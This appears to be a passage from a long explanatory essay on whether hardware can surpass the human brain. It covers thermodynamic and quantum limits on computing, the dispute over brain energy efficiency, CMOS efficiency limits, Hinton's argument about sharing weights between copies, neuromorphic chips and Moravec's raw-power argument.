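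The Toffoli gate can compute AND without losing information. It has three inputs, X, Y and Z. It passes X and Y through unchanged and flips Z only if both are 1, so if Z starts at 0, it ends up as X AND Y. Applying the gate again returns Z to 0. Engineers can build any logic circuit from gates like this, and in 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could do every calculation using only reversible steps.

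A long reversible calculation fills the memory with intermediate results, and erasing them would generate the heat that reversibility avoids. De Garis (2001) explained the solution for general readers in *The Artilect War*, a book draft with the same title as his later paper. The machine runs the calculation forwards, copies the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards, which removes the intermediate results and returns the machine to its starting state. Only the copy of the answer remains, so the unavoidable heat depends on the length of the answer and not on the length of the calculation. An experiment described in *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) supports the principle. Physicists moved charge through a resistor without erasing any known information, and lost much less energy than $kT \ln 2$.

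Reversible computing takes roughly twice as long, as de Garis acknowledged, because the machine has to go back through every step, and it needs enough memory to hold the intermediate results until then. Friction is a bigger problem. Barros and colleagues calculated the work needed to shift their beam's resting point, which erases nothing, and found that even the best possible procedure took work inversely proportional to the time allowed. A machine in contact with its surroundings can therefore bring the energy loss per step close to zero only by taking its steps very slowly. A perfectly isolated machine would avoid this trade-off, but a machine that has to receive instructions and output results is hard to isolate.

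Third, error correction produces heat. When noise flips a bit at random, the machine has to find the error and remove it, which erases information. A machine that makes $\epsilon$ errors a second must therefore give off at least $\epsilon kT \ln 2$ watts, even if its logic is reversible.

Chip designers have worked on this for decades. An ordinary chip sends a 1 by connecting a wire to a fixed voltage $V$ and a 0 by draining the charge away. If the wire has capacitance $C$, each charging wastes $\frac{1}{2}CV^2$ as heat, and each draining wastes the same again. A reversible chip raises the voltage gradually and later recovers the charge. If the wire has resistance $R$ and the ramp takes a time $t$ much longer than $RC$, the loss falls to about

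$$\frac{RC}{t}\,CV^2.$$

Charging a capacitor gradually, over ten times $RC$, wastes about a fifth as much energy as charging it abruptly. Lloyd reported in 2000 that engineers had built reversible circuits with considerably lower losses than conventional ones. Vaire Computing, an American start-up, is trying to use the idea in mainstream chips, and t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (2026) calls its first component promising but says more demonstrators are needed. The technology is still far from a reversible processor that competes with a conventional one.

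### How fast matter can compute

Landauer's limit says nothing about speed. In 1962 Hans Bremermann, a mathematician at Berkeley, proposed a maximum rate that depends only on a computer's mass $m$. He combined Einstein's $E = mc^2$ with the quantum rule that relates energy to frequency through Planck's constant $h$ ($6.6 \times 10^{-34}$ joule-seconds), which gives

$$\frac{mc^2}{h} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{50}$$

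bits a second for one kilogram. Researchers still cite the limit. Scharf and Witkowski (2023), in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, list it among the constraints on all computing matter, living or artificial. But Lloyd notes that critics had faulted the derivation, partly because Bremermann misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time.

In 1998 two physicists supplied a proper proof of a similar limit. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, asked how soon a quantum system can reach a state that a measurement could reliably tell apart from the state it started in. A computer must make at least one such change to flip a bit. They showed that a system with average energy $E$ needs a time of at least

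$$t = \frac{h}{4E},$$

so it can flip at most $4E/h$ times a second. Here $E$ counts only the energy above the system's lowest possible level.

The proof takes a few lines. A quantum state is a mixture of parts with definite energies $E_n$, which have weights $p_n$ adding up to 1. Each part oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. The overlap between the state at time $t$ and the original is

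$$S(t) = \sum_n p_n\, e^{-2\pi i E_n t/h},$$

and the two states are fully distinguishable when $S(t) = 0$. Now $\cos x \ge 1 - \frac{2}{\pi}(x + \sin x)$ for every $x \ge 0$. Applying this to each part and adding up gives

$$\mathrm{Re}\,S \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{4Et}{h} + \frac{2}{\pi}\,\mathrm{Im}\,S.$$

When $S = 0$, its real and imaginary parts are both zero, so $4Et/h$ must be at least 1.

Earlier theorems had limited how fast a system can change by using the spread of its energy instead of the average. Because a system can have a very large spread with a modest average, those theorems did not rule out arbitrarily fast change at a modest average energy. Margolus and Levitin ruled it out. They also found that a system can reach the full rate of $4E/h$ only by flipping back and forth between two states. A long computation has to pass through many different states, so its limit is half that,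 $2E/h$. Each extra joule therefore allows at most about $3 \times 10^{33}$ more operations a second.

Dividing the work among more processors doesn't increase the total speed if they share the same energy. A thousand gates sharing the energy of one gate each run at a thousandth of its speed. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) shows that only very special states reach the limit. A system can't reach it if noise has left it with some chance of being in each of its possible states, as is the case for any warm object that has settled to the temperature of its surroundings.

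### How much fits in, and how it gets out

The limit on memory comes from the study of black holes. Jacob Bekenstein, who had shown that a black hole has an entropy proportional to its surface area, asked what happens to the entropy of an object that falls in. If the object held too much entropy for its size and energy, the black hole would not grow enough to make up for the loss, and the second law would fail. A region of radius $R$ that contains energy $E$ can therefore hold at most

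$$I = \frac{2\pi R E}{\hbar c \ln 2}$$

bits, where $c$ is the speed of light and $\hbar$ is $h/2\pi$. For a kilogram of matter in a litre this is about $10^{42}$ bits. No one expects to get near it with a litre of anything, since only a black hole is known to reach the bound exactly.

A bigger computer can hold more information, but its parts take longer to communicate. Light travels 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a signal needs at least a third of a billionth of a second to cross a machine 10 centimetres wide. If the parts switch much faster than that, they have to do most of their work without input from the far side. This suits problems that split into many independent pieces, but a larger machine may be no quicker on problems where each step depends on the result of the previous one.

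A computer's heat has to leave through its surface. Doubling the computer's width, height and depth gives it eight times the volume but only four times the surface, so if each cubic centimetre produces the same heat, each square centimetre of surface must shed twice as much. Pumping coolant through the inside delays the problem, but the coolant takes up room and still has to carry the heat out.

### Lloyd's one-kilogram laptop

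Lloyd put these limits together by asking what a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre could do if nothing but physics held it back. Its total energy is $mc^2 = 9 \times 10^{16}$ joules, as much as an explosion of about 21 million tons of TNT. If all of it went into computing, the Margolus-Levitin theorem would allow

$$\frac{4mc^2}{h} \approx 5.4 \times 10^{50}$$

operations a second.

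He estimated the memory capacity from the largest entropy that this much energy can have in one litre. Treating the contents as pure radiation gives a temperature of about 590 million kelvin and an entropy of $2 \times 10^8$ joules per kelvin. Dividing the entropy by $k \ln 2$ gives $2.1 \times 10^{31}$ bits. Including other kinds of particle would increase this slightly. The estimate is far below Bekenstein's bound, but it corresponds to a physical state that could exist, at least briefly.

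Each bit would flip about $10^{19}$ times a second, or ten billion times while a signal crossed the machine. Lloyd also considered compressing the kilogram until it became a black hole with a radius of $1.5 \times 10^{-27}$ metres. The limit on operations per second would stay the same and the signal delay would almost disappear, but the memory would shrink to $3.8 \times 10^{16}$ bits. The black hole would also evaporate within about $10^{-19}$ seconds. Determining whether it could return the result of a calculation would require a theory of quantum gravity, which nobody has.

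| One kilogram of | Operations a second | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laptop in 2000 | $10^{10}$ | $10^{10}$ |
| Ordinary matter with one bit per atom | $10^{40}$ | $10^{25}$ |
| Matter turned wholly into radiation | $5 \times 10^{50}$ | $2 \times 10^{31}$ |
| Black hole | $5 \times 10^{50}$ | $4 \times 10^{16}$ |

Nobody could build the radiation version. An engineer would have to turn the whole kilogram of matter into radiation, as a nuclear bomb does with a tiny part of its fuel, then hold the radiation in a litre box and control it throughout a calculation. Lloyd remarked that "packaging issues alone" made it unlikely that anyone would reach the memory limit. His calculation assumes complete control over the state of every particle, which he admitted would be hard to achieve.

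Even with complete control, the laptop would overheat. It has to remove errors through its surface, and they can leave no faster than the speed of light, so it could tolerate only about one error in ten billion operations. Removing errors at that rate would take $4 \times 10^{26}$ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output, and the laptop would turn over its entire mass-energy in less than a nanosecond. Lloyd concluded that a real machine would have to run well below the maximum speed.

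Some existing quantum computers operate at the speed limit in the narrow sense that they flip a single atom or nucleus as fast as the energy of that interaction permits. They are still slow, because the interaction involves only a tiny fraction of the atom's energy, and the rest is in the form of mass.

### De Garis's hand-held machine

De Garis didn't propose turning matter into radiation. He wanted ordinary atoms, each storing a 1 when one of its electrons was in a raised energy level and a 0 when it was not. An object the size of an apple would hold about $10^{24}$ of them, and he assumed that each could switch in a femtosecond, or $10^{-15}$ seconds. The product is

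$$10^{24} \times 10^{15} = 10^{39}$$

flips a second, a tenth of the figure he gave. (Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter does come to $10^{40}$, but for a full kilogram with about $10^{25}$ atoms.) A factor of ten hardly matters to his case, since $10^{39}$ is still $10^{23}$ times his own estimate for the brain.

Suppose first that the machine used conventional logic and erased a bit with every flip. At room temperature it would give off

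$$10^{39} \times 2.9 \times 10^{-21} \approx 3 \times 10^{18}$$

watts, about 17 times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. De Garis wrote that such circuits would explode, and he was right. After a few hundred flips each atom would have received enough heat to break its chemical bonds, which would take less than a trillionth of a second. This is why he called the discovery of reversible computing one of the greatest of the twentieth century. His plans depend on it completely.

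Reversible logic removes the heat only if the machine almost never makes an error. If the machine were allowed to give off 100 watts, about as much as an old light bulb, it could erase $3.5 \times 10^{22}$ bits a second, or one for every $3 \times 10^{16}$ flips, and all of its errors would have to fit within that allowance. An ordinary excited atom gives up its energy as light after about ten billionths of a second, enough time for only ten million flips. Some excited states last far longer, but a designer would need one that also switches in a femtosecond on command and is not disturbed by its neighbours a fraction of a nanometre away.

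The switching speed causes trouble too. By the Margolus-Levitin theorem, an atom that flips in $10^{-15}$ seconds needs an average energy of at least

$$\frac{h}{4 \times 10^{-15}} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{-19}$$

joules, or about one electronvolt, and twice that if it has to go through a long sequence of different states. The bonds that hold solids together have energies of a few electronvolts. So de Garis's speed isn't forbidden, but it is close to the fastest that ordinary matter could stand. If the atoms were carbon, the whole machine would weigh 20 grams and hold about twice as much energy as the same weight of TNT. Slowing the switching a thousandfold would cut the energy needed a thousandfold and still leave $10^{36}$ flips a second, which looks like a much better bargain.

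Lloyd pointed out that getting data in and out of machines of this kind would also be difficult. Reading out $10^{24}$ bits through a single channel at $10^{12}$ bits a second would take more than 30,000 years, so the machine would need an enormous number of channels working at once, all connected to individual atoms.

De Garis thought that heatless circuits could be any size, up to that of an asteroid. At the $10^{52}$ flips a second he claimed for it, his asteroid-sized artilect would give off as much heat as 75,000 suns if it used conventional logic. With reversible logic, its surface area would still limit how much heat it could shed. An asteroid 6 kilometres across at room temperature can radiate about $5 \times 10^{10}$ watts, so the artilect could erase at most one bit for every $5 \times 10^{20}$ flips. This requirement is more than ten thousand times stricter than the one for the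 hand-held machine.

Signal delay also undermines de Garis's 2001 suggestion that an artilect hundreds of kilometres across could do four years of human work in picoseconds (trillionths of a second) or less by spreading its thinking over its whole body. Light travels about a third of a millimetre in a picosecond and would take about a millisecond to cross such a machine. No thought that involved the whole machine could therefore finish in picoseconds, though it might do a vast amount of work in parallel.

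He believed his numbers were, if anything, too small, because an artilect would also be a quantum computer. A quantum register of $N$ bits can hold a blend of all $2^N$ settings, but this does not give it $2^N$ times the computing capacity, as he thought. Reading the register returns only one setting, and physicists know how to extract a useful answer from the blend for only some kinds of problem. The Margolus-Levitin limit also applies to quantum computers. Besides physical limits, Scharf and Witkowski list mathematical ones, since the number of steps a problem takes may grow steeply with its size. If an ordinary program has to try every combination of a set of yes-or-no choices, a machine $10^{23}$ times as fast as another can handle only 76 more choices in the same time.

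The known physical limits still don't rule out the forecast's second claim, that hardware can go far beyond the brain. A hand-held computer that used no reversible logic and ran at 100 watts at the Landauer limit could erase $3.5 \times 10^{22}$ bits a second. Even if each useful operation erased a thousand bits, the computer would do more than $10^{19}$ operations a second, thousands of times de Garis's figure for the brain. The claim therefore doesn't depend on his figure of $10^{39}$ or anything near it.

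De Garis went further, arguing that if theory gives no reason to think quantum computers with $10^{40}$ parts are impossible, "science will eventually find a way to create such machines". But the limits depend only on quantities such as mass, temperature and size, so they are the same for a kilogram of sand as for a kilogram of processors. They don't show how to wire up $10^{24}$ atoms, keep each one in the right state, or make the device at a price anyone would pay.

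## Whether artificial hardware can exceed the brain

Mass-produced chips are already far faster, more exact and easier to copy than the brain, but they use more energy. Researchers disagree about how much of the energy gap engineers can close, and about whether a machine would have to close it to surpass people.

### Brain and machine, property by property

Most of the figures below come from Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022), an essay on the web forum LessWrong, and from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu. The example chip is Nvidia's H100, a processor with 80 billion transistors that AI companies began using in 2022.

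| Property | Human brain | Machine | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal speed | up to 100 metres a second | about 150 million metres a second | Machine |
| Switching rate | up to 1,000 times a second | 1.8 billion times a second | Machine |
| Size | limited by the skull | up to a whole building | Machine |
| Memory | about $10^{15}$ bits | about $6 \times 10^{11}$ bits per H100 | Brain over one chip, data centre over brain |
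| Precision | about 5 bits per synapse | 4 to 64 bits, as the programmer chooses | Machine |
| Copying | impossible so far | exact | Machine |
| Lifespan | decades | about 5 years for a chip, no fixed limit for its software | Machine |
| Power | 20 watts | 700 watts per H100 | Brain |

Because electronic signals travel faster than nerve signals, a computer can usefully be much larger than a brain. The fastest nerve signals take about a millisecond to cross 10 centimetres of brain. An electronic signal covers 150 kilometres in that time, so a computer 150 kilometres wide would have no more internal delay than a brain. A hall of processors 100 metres across would have about 1/1,500 of that delay. Human brains did not evolve to such sizes because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal and a person has to find enough food to supply the brain with energy.

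The gap between hardware and the brain is smaller for memory. Cannell assumes the brain has $2 \times 10^{14}$ synapses that each store about 5 bits, for a total of 125 terabytes. Holding that much would take about 1,600 H100s, or 650 of Nvidia's B200, a newer chip that many data centres run in 2026. A large data centre has tens of thousands of such chips, so it has more fast memory than a brain. The brain still has the advantage of storing its data in the synapses that use it.

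### The energy of one synaptic event

Suppose that a 20-watt brain handles $10^{15}$ synaptic events a second, each of them one spike arriving at one synapse. It then spends

$$\frac{20}{10^{15}} = 2 \times 10^{-14}$$

joules on each event. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, so the brain spends roughly seven million times Landauer's minimum.

Measurements of metabolism give a similar figure. According to *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012), a synapse in the primate cortex consumes between 160,000 and 280,000 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, every second. At about $10^{-19}$ joules per molecule, that is around $2 \times 10^{-14}$ joules per spike if the synapse receives one spike a second. But $10^{15}$ events a second is at the top of the range that measured firing rates support.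 At $10^{14}$ events a second, each event would use ten times as much energy.

About 38 per cent of this energy keeps neurons and their supporting cells electrically charged and ready, and only about 13 per cent is used for spikes. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025) describes a review of brain scans which found that an active task raises consumption by just 5 per cent over rest, when neurons are still firing.

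By Nvidia's figures, the B200 chip performs $2.25 \times 10^{15}$ 16-bit operations a second on 1,000 watts, or about $4 \times 10^{-13}$ joules per operation. If one operation is equivalent to one synaptic event, the chip is about 20 times less efficient than the brain. In its 4-bit mode, which is closer to the precision of a synapse, the factor falls to about five. If the brain handles only $10^{14}$ events a second, the chip in that mode is more efficient than the brain.

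That favors the chip, which reaches its rated speed only when it can reuse each piece of data many times. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules ($2 \times 10^{-14}$ joules), but fetching them from memory can take 64,000 times as much, according to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*. Cannell estimated that a graphics processor would use almost 3,000 joules to read every connection in a brain-sized network once, so reading them all 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. He estimated that each network would need a kilowatt or less if about 1,000 processors ran 1,000 copies at once, because one reading of the connections would then serve every copy.

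The brain also uses more energy to move information than to process it. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, separated the energy neurons use to combine their inputs from the energy they use to send spikes over a distance. *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, a preprint of the study, gives 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for communication. The ratio depends on how the two are defined. An earlier version, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), gave 0.2 watts for computation and a ratio of a little over 20, and Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) had attributed 99.998 per cent of a neuron's energy use to communication under a different definition.

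Levy and Calvert also found that a neuron's computing costs about $10^8$ times the physical ideal, which doesn't match the factor of seven million. The discrepancy arises because nobody knows how many bits a synapse or a neuron really erases. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, showed how far the answer can move. In one mathematical model of a neural network, each spike destroys about one bit of information. With $10^{11}$ neurons firing once a second, the least possible power is $3 \times 10^{-10}$ watts, and the brain uses nearly $10^{11}$ times as much. But suppose that a synapse's useful work includes everything in the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which take 1.2 million FLOPs to simulate for one second. Then the brain is only about seven times above the limit, even if each FLOP erases a single bit. (Both results correct for the low energy per bit that Sandberg used.)

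*Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* (Ma and Guo, 2026) makes the most extreme claim. It simulates small groups of neurons arranged on spheres, finds that they settle into long repeating patterns, and treats these patterns as the brain's way of storing and processing information. Scaled up to the whole brain, the model gives $6 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP/s and a power only 1.26 times the Landauer limit. But at one bit per operation, the limit for that speed is just 0.02 watts, so the near-perfect efficiency must come from counting a great many bits for each operation. It is hard to give this result much weight when an energy audit puts the brain's energy use at $10^8$ times the limit.

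### The brain-efficiency dispute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had claimed that the brain's energy efficiency is about a million times below the limit. If so, hardware could keep improving by about that much after it matched the brain. Cannell put the possible improvement closer to tenfold. He expected machines to reach human level only near the end of Moore's law for ordinary chips, leaving little room for a sudden leap.

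Cannell began with the energy of a single bit. Landauer's minimum is about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature, but he held that a bit which has to survive noise needs 0.1 to 1 electronvolt. He then divided every wire into "tiles" about a nanometre long and assumed that a signal spends the energy of one such bit in each, or about $10^{-19}$ joules. The brain has roughly a billion metres of wiring ($10^{18}$ nanometres), which carries about 10 bits a second, so the minimum power for its wiring comes to

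$$10 \times 10^{18} \times 10^{-19} = 1 \text{ watt}.$$

The synapses also need energy. Cannell treated each one as an analogue multiplier, which represents a number by how many charged particles flow. The random variation in a flow of $N$ particles is about $\sqrt{N}$, so telling 256 levels apart (8 bits) takes about $256^2$, or 65,000, particles. He allowed 100,000, at 0.1 electronvolts each, and estimated between 0.1 and 1 watt for the whole brain. Adding the wiring brings the total to within about a factor of ten of the 10 watts he assumed the brain uses.

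*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a LessWrong post by DaemonicSigil, replies to Cannell. Storing a bit reliably may take 1 electronvolt, but a machine can in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Physics does not require multiplication to be analogue, and a digital circuit could multiply two 8-bit numbers using less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 on Cannell's account. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

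Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional computers, which throw away the energy of each bit, and agreed that he should have said so more consistently. He still maintained that an erasure can reach Landauer's minimum only if it takes forever or fails half the time. Experiments with a vibrating beam by Barros and colleagues are evidence against this claim, because an erasure lasting a hundred vibrations used only about 7 per cent more energy than the minimum.

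The part about wires drew the most damaging criticism. Cannell and two others offered prize money for technical criticism, and *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports the result. Steven Byrnes, a physicist, objected that a wire is not a row of separate bits. When the voltage at one end of a chip's wire rises over a tenth of a nanosecond, the voltage along the whole wire rises with it. No stretch of the wire holds a different value that the signal has to overwrite, so Landauer's principle does not apply to each nanometre.

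Another winner, spxtr, offered a coaxial cable as a counterexample. A 100-metre cable carrying a one-watt signal at 5 gigahertz could deliver about 160 billion bits a second and lose about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, compared with Cannell's lowest figure of 10. This refutes the claim of a physical minimum, but it doesn't show that engineers can build chips that way, because a coaxial cable is much thicker than a wire on a chip.

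Cannell had pointed out that his model correctly predicts what real chip wires lose, about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre at 1 volt. But the ordinary formula for charging a wire, $\frac{1}{2}CV^2$, gives the same number. Chip wires have a capacitance of about 0.2 picofarads per millimetre, so

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.2 \times 10^{-12} \times 1^2 = 10^{-13} \text{ joules},$$

which is 100 femtojoules. By this formula the loss falls with the square of the voltage. A wire at 0.1 volts would lose only 1 femtojoule per millimetre, a tenth of Cannell's minimum for that voltage.

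Cannell also argued that heat prevents the brain from being much smaller than it is. He calculated that a brain a tenth as wide, using the same power, would reach about 1,180 kelvin, based on the formula for an object that cools by radiation. A commenter objected that blood cools the brain and that shorter wires would reduce its power. Cannell replied that halving the width would at best halve the heat while cutting the surface area to a quarter. His reply is fair for a brain cooled by blood, but weaker for a machine whose designers can use a colder liquid.

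The contest's organiser, who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, became "much more skeptical" and thought the tile model was probably invalid. He called himself a layman on the physics, but the technical objections hold up regardless of his opinion.

A weaker version of Cannell's claim is still plausible. The brain may be close to the best that neurons can do, given that they have to pump ions and send spikes down long fibres. Levy and Calvert calculated how many synaptic inputs a neuron should need to fire if evolution had maximised the bits computed per joule, including the energy used for communication. Their two calculations gave about 2,500 and 2,000, close enough to suggest that evolution did favour energy efficiency. This is little evidence about the limits of chips, which don't rely on pumping ions.

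Machines could surpass people even if Cannell had been right about everything, because a company can improve a machine by buying more electricity, while a brain has to run on 20 watts. Cannell himself thought the world could power billions of artificial agents at a kilowatt each without dramatically increasing its energy production, and he expected digital minds to have their largest effect through their speed.

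### How much better silicon can get

Ho and colleagues estimated how far the standard kind of chip, known as CMOS, can still improve. They modelled the energy of one operation as the sum of two parts, switching transistors and charging wires:

$$E = Q_S N_T + C_L L N V^2.$$

Here $Q_S$ is the energy to switch one transistor and $N_T$ is the number of transistors that switch. For the wires, $C_L$ is the capacitance per metre, $L$ is the average length, $N$ is the number of wires charged and $V$ is the voltage. They left out current that leaks through idle transistors because they calculated that it would probably be negligible.

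They could not say exactly what these quantities will be in the best possible chip, so they chose a range for each. For example, they thought that a 4-bit operation would switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors, and that the voltage could fall to between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. A computer then drew values at random from these ranges many times. The typical result was $4.7 \times 10^{15}$ 4-bit operations per joule. Multiplying 16-bit numbers takes about 16 times as much circuitry as multiplying 4-bit numbers, so this corresponds to $2.9 \times 10^{14}$ 16-bit operations per joule, 207 times what the H100 achieves.

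The estimated 207-fold remaining gain has a standard deviation of a factor of five in either direction, so the true figure could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. At the recent rate of doubling every 2.7 years, efficiency would take about 21 years to improve 207-fold. The B200 came about two years after the H100 and is about 1.6 times as efficient, which is almost exactly on that trend and leaves a gain of about 130-fold.

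A chip at the estimated limit would run at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain, on about 3.5 watts, or 0.2 watts with 4-bit numbers. Ordinary silicon could therefore also be more energy-efficient than the brain, if that estimate is right and the chip can keep its data close enough. Cannell had estimated that the graphics processors of 2021 were within a factor of 10 to 100 of their limits, which is fairly close to this estimate. He and his critics disagreed much more about physics than about the chips that companies are likely to build.

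The estimate excludes reversible, analogue and optical chips, as well as chips that compute inside their memory, any of which might do better. Electricity is also not yet the main expense. Ho and colleagues calculated that powering an H100 for five years cost about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's 2023 price.

### The same task by another route

Comparisons of energy per operation assume that a machine has to perform as many operations as a brain. The physicist Lawrence Krauss relied on this assumption in 2015, when he argued that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need 10 terawatts, within a factor of two of all the power humanity used. He expected computers to take about 120 years to become as efficient as the brain.

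Sandberg wrote his paper in reply to Krauss. He worked backwards from Krauss's figure of 10 terawatts, using the average efficiency of the world's computers at the time, and found that Krauss must have assumed about $4 \times 10^{20}$ operations a second, more than most estimates for the brain. An H100, which came out seven years after Krauss wrote, does about $10^{15}$ operations a second on 700 watts. 400,000 of them would reach the speed Krauss assumed on 280 megawatts, about 36,000 times less power than he expected.

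Sandberg's main objection was that a machine need not do a task the way a brain does. Adding a thousand numbers takes a person about an hour, during which a 20-watt brain uses 72,000 joules. A computer that draws 100 watts and finishes in ten microseconds uses a thousandth of a joule, about 70 million times less. The brain uses more because it does arithmetic with machinery that evolved for other purposes, and it represents each number through the activity of a great many neurons.

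The reverse is true when a computer imitates neurons. *Information Thermodynamics* gives a power draw of about 400,000 watts for the supercomputer behind the Blue Brain Project, which simulated brain tissue in realistic detail. Sandberg thought that simpler models of neurons could cut energy use by a factor of 100 compared with detailed ones, and purpose-built hardware by another factor of 10 to 100. A machine designed from scratch might not need to simulate neurons at all. He concluded that the brain proves only that a system of its efficiency can exist, and that the same mental tasks might take far less energy.

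They might also take more, because arithmetic is close to the best possible case for a computer. Sandberg admitted that no one can say what thinking in general requires until someone understands intelligence. His argument removes a reason to think machines can't compete, but it doesn't show that they will do well on the tasks brains do best.

### Copies that share what they learn

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks that digital machines have an advantage that matters more than energy. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, starts from the fact that many computers can run exactly the same network. Each copy can study different data and work out how it would change its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. The copies then average their changes. If there are $K$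 copies and copy $k$ proposes the change $\Delta w_k$, every copy updates its weights $w$ to

$$w + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \Delta w_k.$$

All the copies are still identical afterwards, and each has learned something from data that only the others saw.

People can't share knowledge by exchanging changes to their neural connections, because no two brains have the same connections. A teacher has to put knowledge into words, and the student has to adjust until he or she can produce similar answers. At five words a second and 10 bits a word, speech carries perhaps 50 bits a second. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. Sending a 16-bit change for every weight would require $2.8 \times 10^{12}$ bits, which would take about 1,800 years to say aloud. Much of that information is redundant, but speech would still be vastly slower.

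Copying a model exactly from one machine to another requires every transistor to reliably produce the same result as its counterpart on every other chip, which takes precise manufacturing and a lot of energy. Hinton's alternative is a machine that learns to use the quirks of its own analogue components, as a brain presumably does. It could run on very little power, but its weights would be useless in a machine with different quirks. He calls such computation "mortal" because the knowledge is lost when the hardware fails. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that a chip saves energy by letting its own physics do the calculation instead of imitating it with digital logic, and that this also makes the computation mortal, because the physics varies slightly from chip to chip. *Mortal Computation* (2023) considers the loss worthwhile because the hardware is cheaper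 to make and run.

Hinton also thinks digital machines have a better learning method. Backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how each weight should change, works better in large networks than any method yet found for analogue hardware. He concluded that digital systems are probably far better than brains at acquiring knowledge and may soon be much more intelligent than people.

The first half of that conclusion seems well supported as a claim about the total amount of knowledge, but is much weaker as a claim about how much a system learns from each example. According to Cannell, GPT-3 trained on about 100 billion words, ten times what a person encounters in a lifetime, and he expected a human-level model to need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person does. Sharing makes up for this inefficiency where data is plentiful, as with text, but helps less where each new example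 requires a long experiment.

Copying also changes the energy comparison. Training GPT-3 took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours, according to *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*. A 20-watt brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first twenty years. But every new person has to learn from the beginning, while a model can be trained once and then copied. With 1,000 copies in use, the training energy per copy is well below what a brain uses in those twenty years.

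### Brain-like chips and living neurons

Neuromorphic chips copy some of the brain's methods for saving energy. They keep memory next to the circuits that use it, and many communicate in spikes, so that a part of the chip does little until a signal reaches it. In one analogue design, the crossbar, input voltages arrive along a set of parallel wires, and a set of output wires crosses them at right angles. The component at each crossing has a conductance that represents one weight. The current through it is the voltage times the conductance, and the currents add up along each output wire, so the grid multiplies and adds without fetching any weights.

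Sandberg cites an analogue learning chip from 2015 that performed about $10^{12}$ operations per joule. That is near the H100's figure, although the chip used a far older manufacturing process and the H100's operations are probably more precise. Scaling up is difficult because spikes have to travel between neurons, and *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems* notes that a design's power budget must cover this communication as well as computing. Intel's Hala Point, one of the largest neuromorphic systems when the company announced it in 2024, has up to 128 billion synapses and draws up to 2,600 watts. Matching the brain's $2 \times 10^{14}$ synapses would take about 1,600 such machines and 4 megawatts, though Intel says the system can run its neurons 20 times as fast as a brain.

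Other researchers use living cells. In 2022 the Australian company Cortical Labs reported that about 800,000 human and mouse neurons in a dish improved at the video game Pong when electrodes signaled the ball's position. In the dispute over Cannell's essay, one commenter suggested growing very large masses of neurons for computing. Cannell replied that the demonstrations so far were small and far from practical technology. Cortical Labs now sells a computer that keeps its neurons alive for up to six months, after which anything they have learned is lost.

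## Whether enough computing produces intelligence

Engineers have built machines that perform more operations a second than most estimates for the brain, but the forecast also assumes that such machines will become intelligent. Critics have attacked this assumption more than any other part of the forecast. Some argue that a machine could never do what people do, while others accept that it could but deny that it would understand what it was doing. Only the first objection, if correct, would undermine the forecast, because a machine could take over people's work or power without understanding anything.

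### The argument over raw power

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, blamed the slow progress of artificial intelligence on its computers. He measured computing power by how unpredictably a system can change. A system that can move to any of $N$ equally likely states in a time $t$ has a power of

$$\frac{\log_2 N}{t}$$

bits a second. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each free to fire or stay silent every millisecond, which gives the brain $4 \times 10^{13}$ bits a second. A PDP-10 managed about $10^7$ at best. Researchers got much less than that, because they shared the machine and wrote their programs in convenient but slow languages, which could leave each of them with only $10^4$. The shortfall was about a million, as in his 1974 estimate.

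Two years later, a chart in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978) placed the PDP-10 between a slug and a bee, and the Cray, then one of the fastest computers in the world, roughly level with the bee. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) complained that research machines had been "stuck at insect brainpower" for decades.

Moravec had two arguments for thinking that computing power was the main thing missing. One was that evolution had produced intelligence several times. The octopus developed its large brain and its eyes independently of the vertebrates, and it can pull the cork from a glass bowl to reach a lobster. Crows solve problems with parts of the brain that mammals lack. Moravec reasoned that if blind trial and error had produced intelligence more than once, it couldn't be extremely hard to build.

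The other was an analogy with flight. Early inventors struggled because their engines were too weak for their weight. Once they had good engines, even clumsy aircraft flew, and designers learned aerodynamics by improving those aircraft. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote. So he expected researchers with fast computers to try many schemes and keep the ones that worked. He didn't expect a fast computer to become intelligent on its own.

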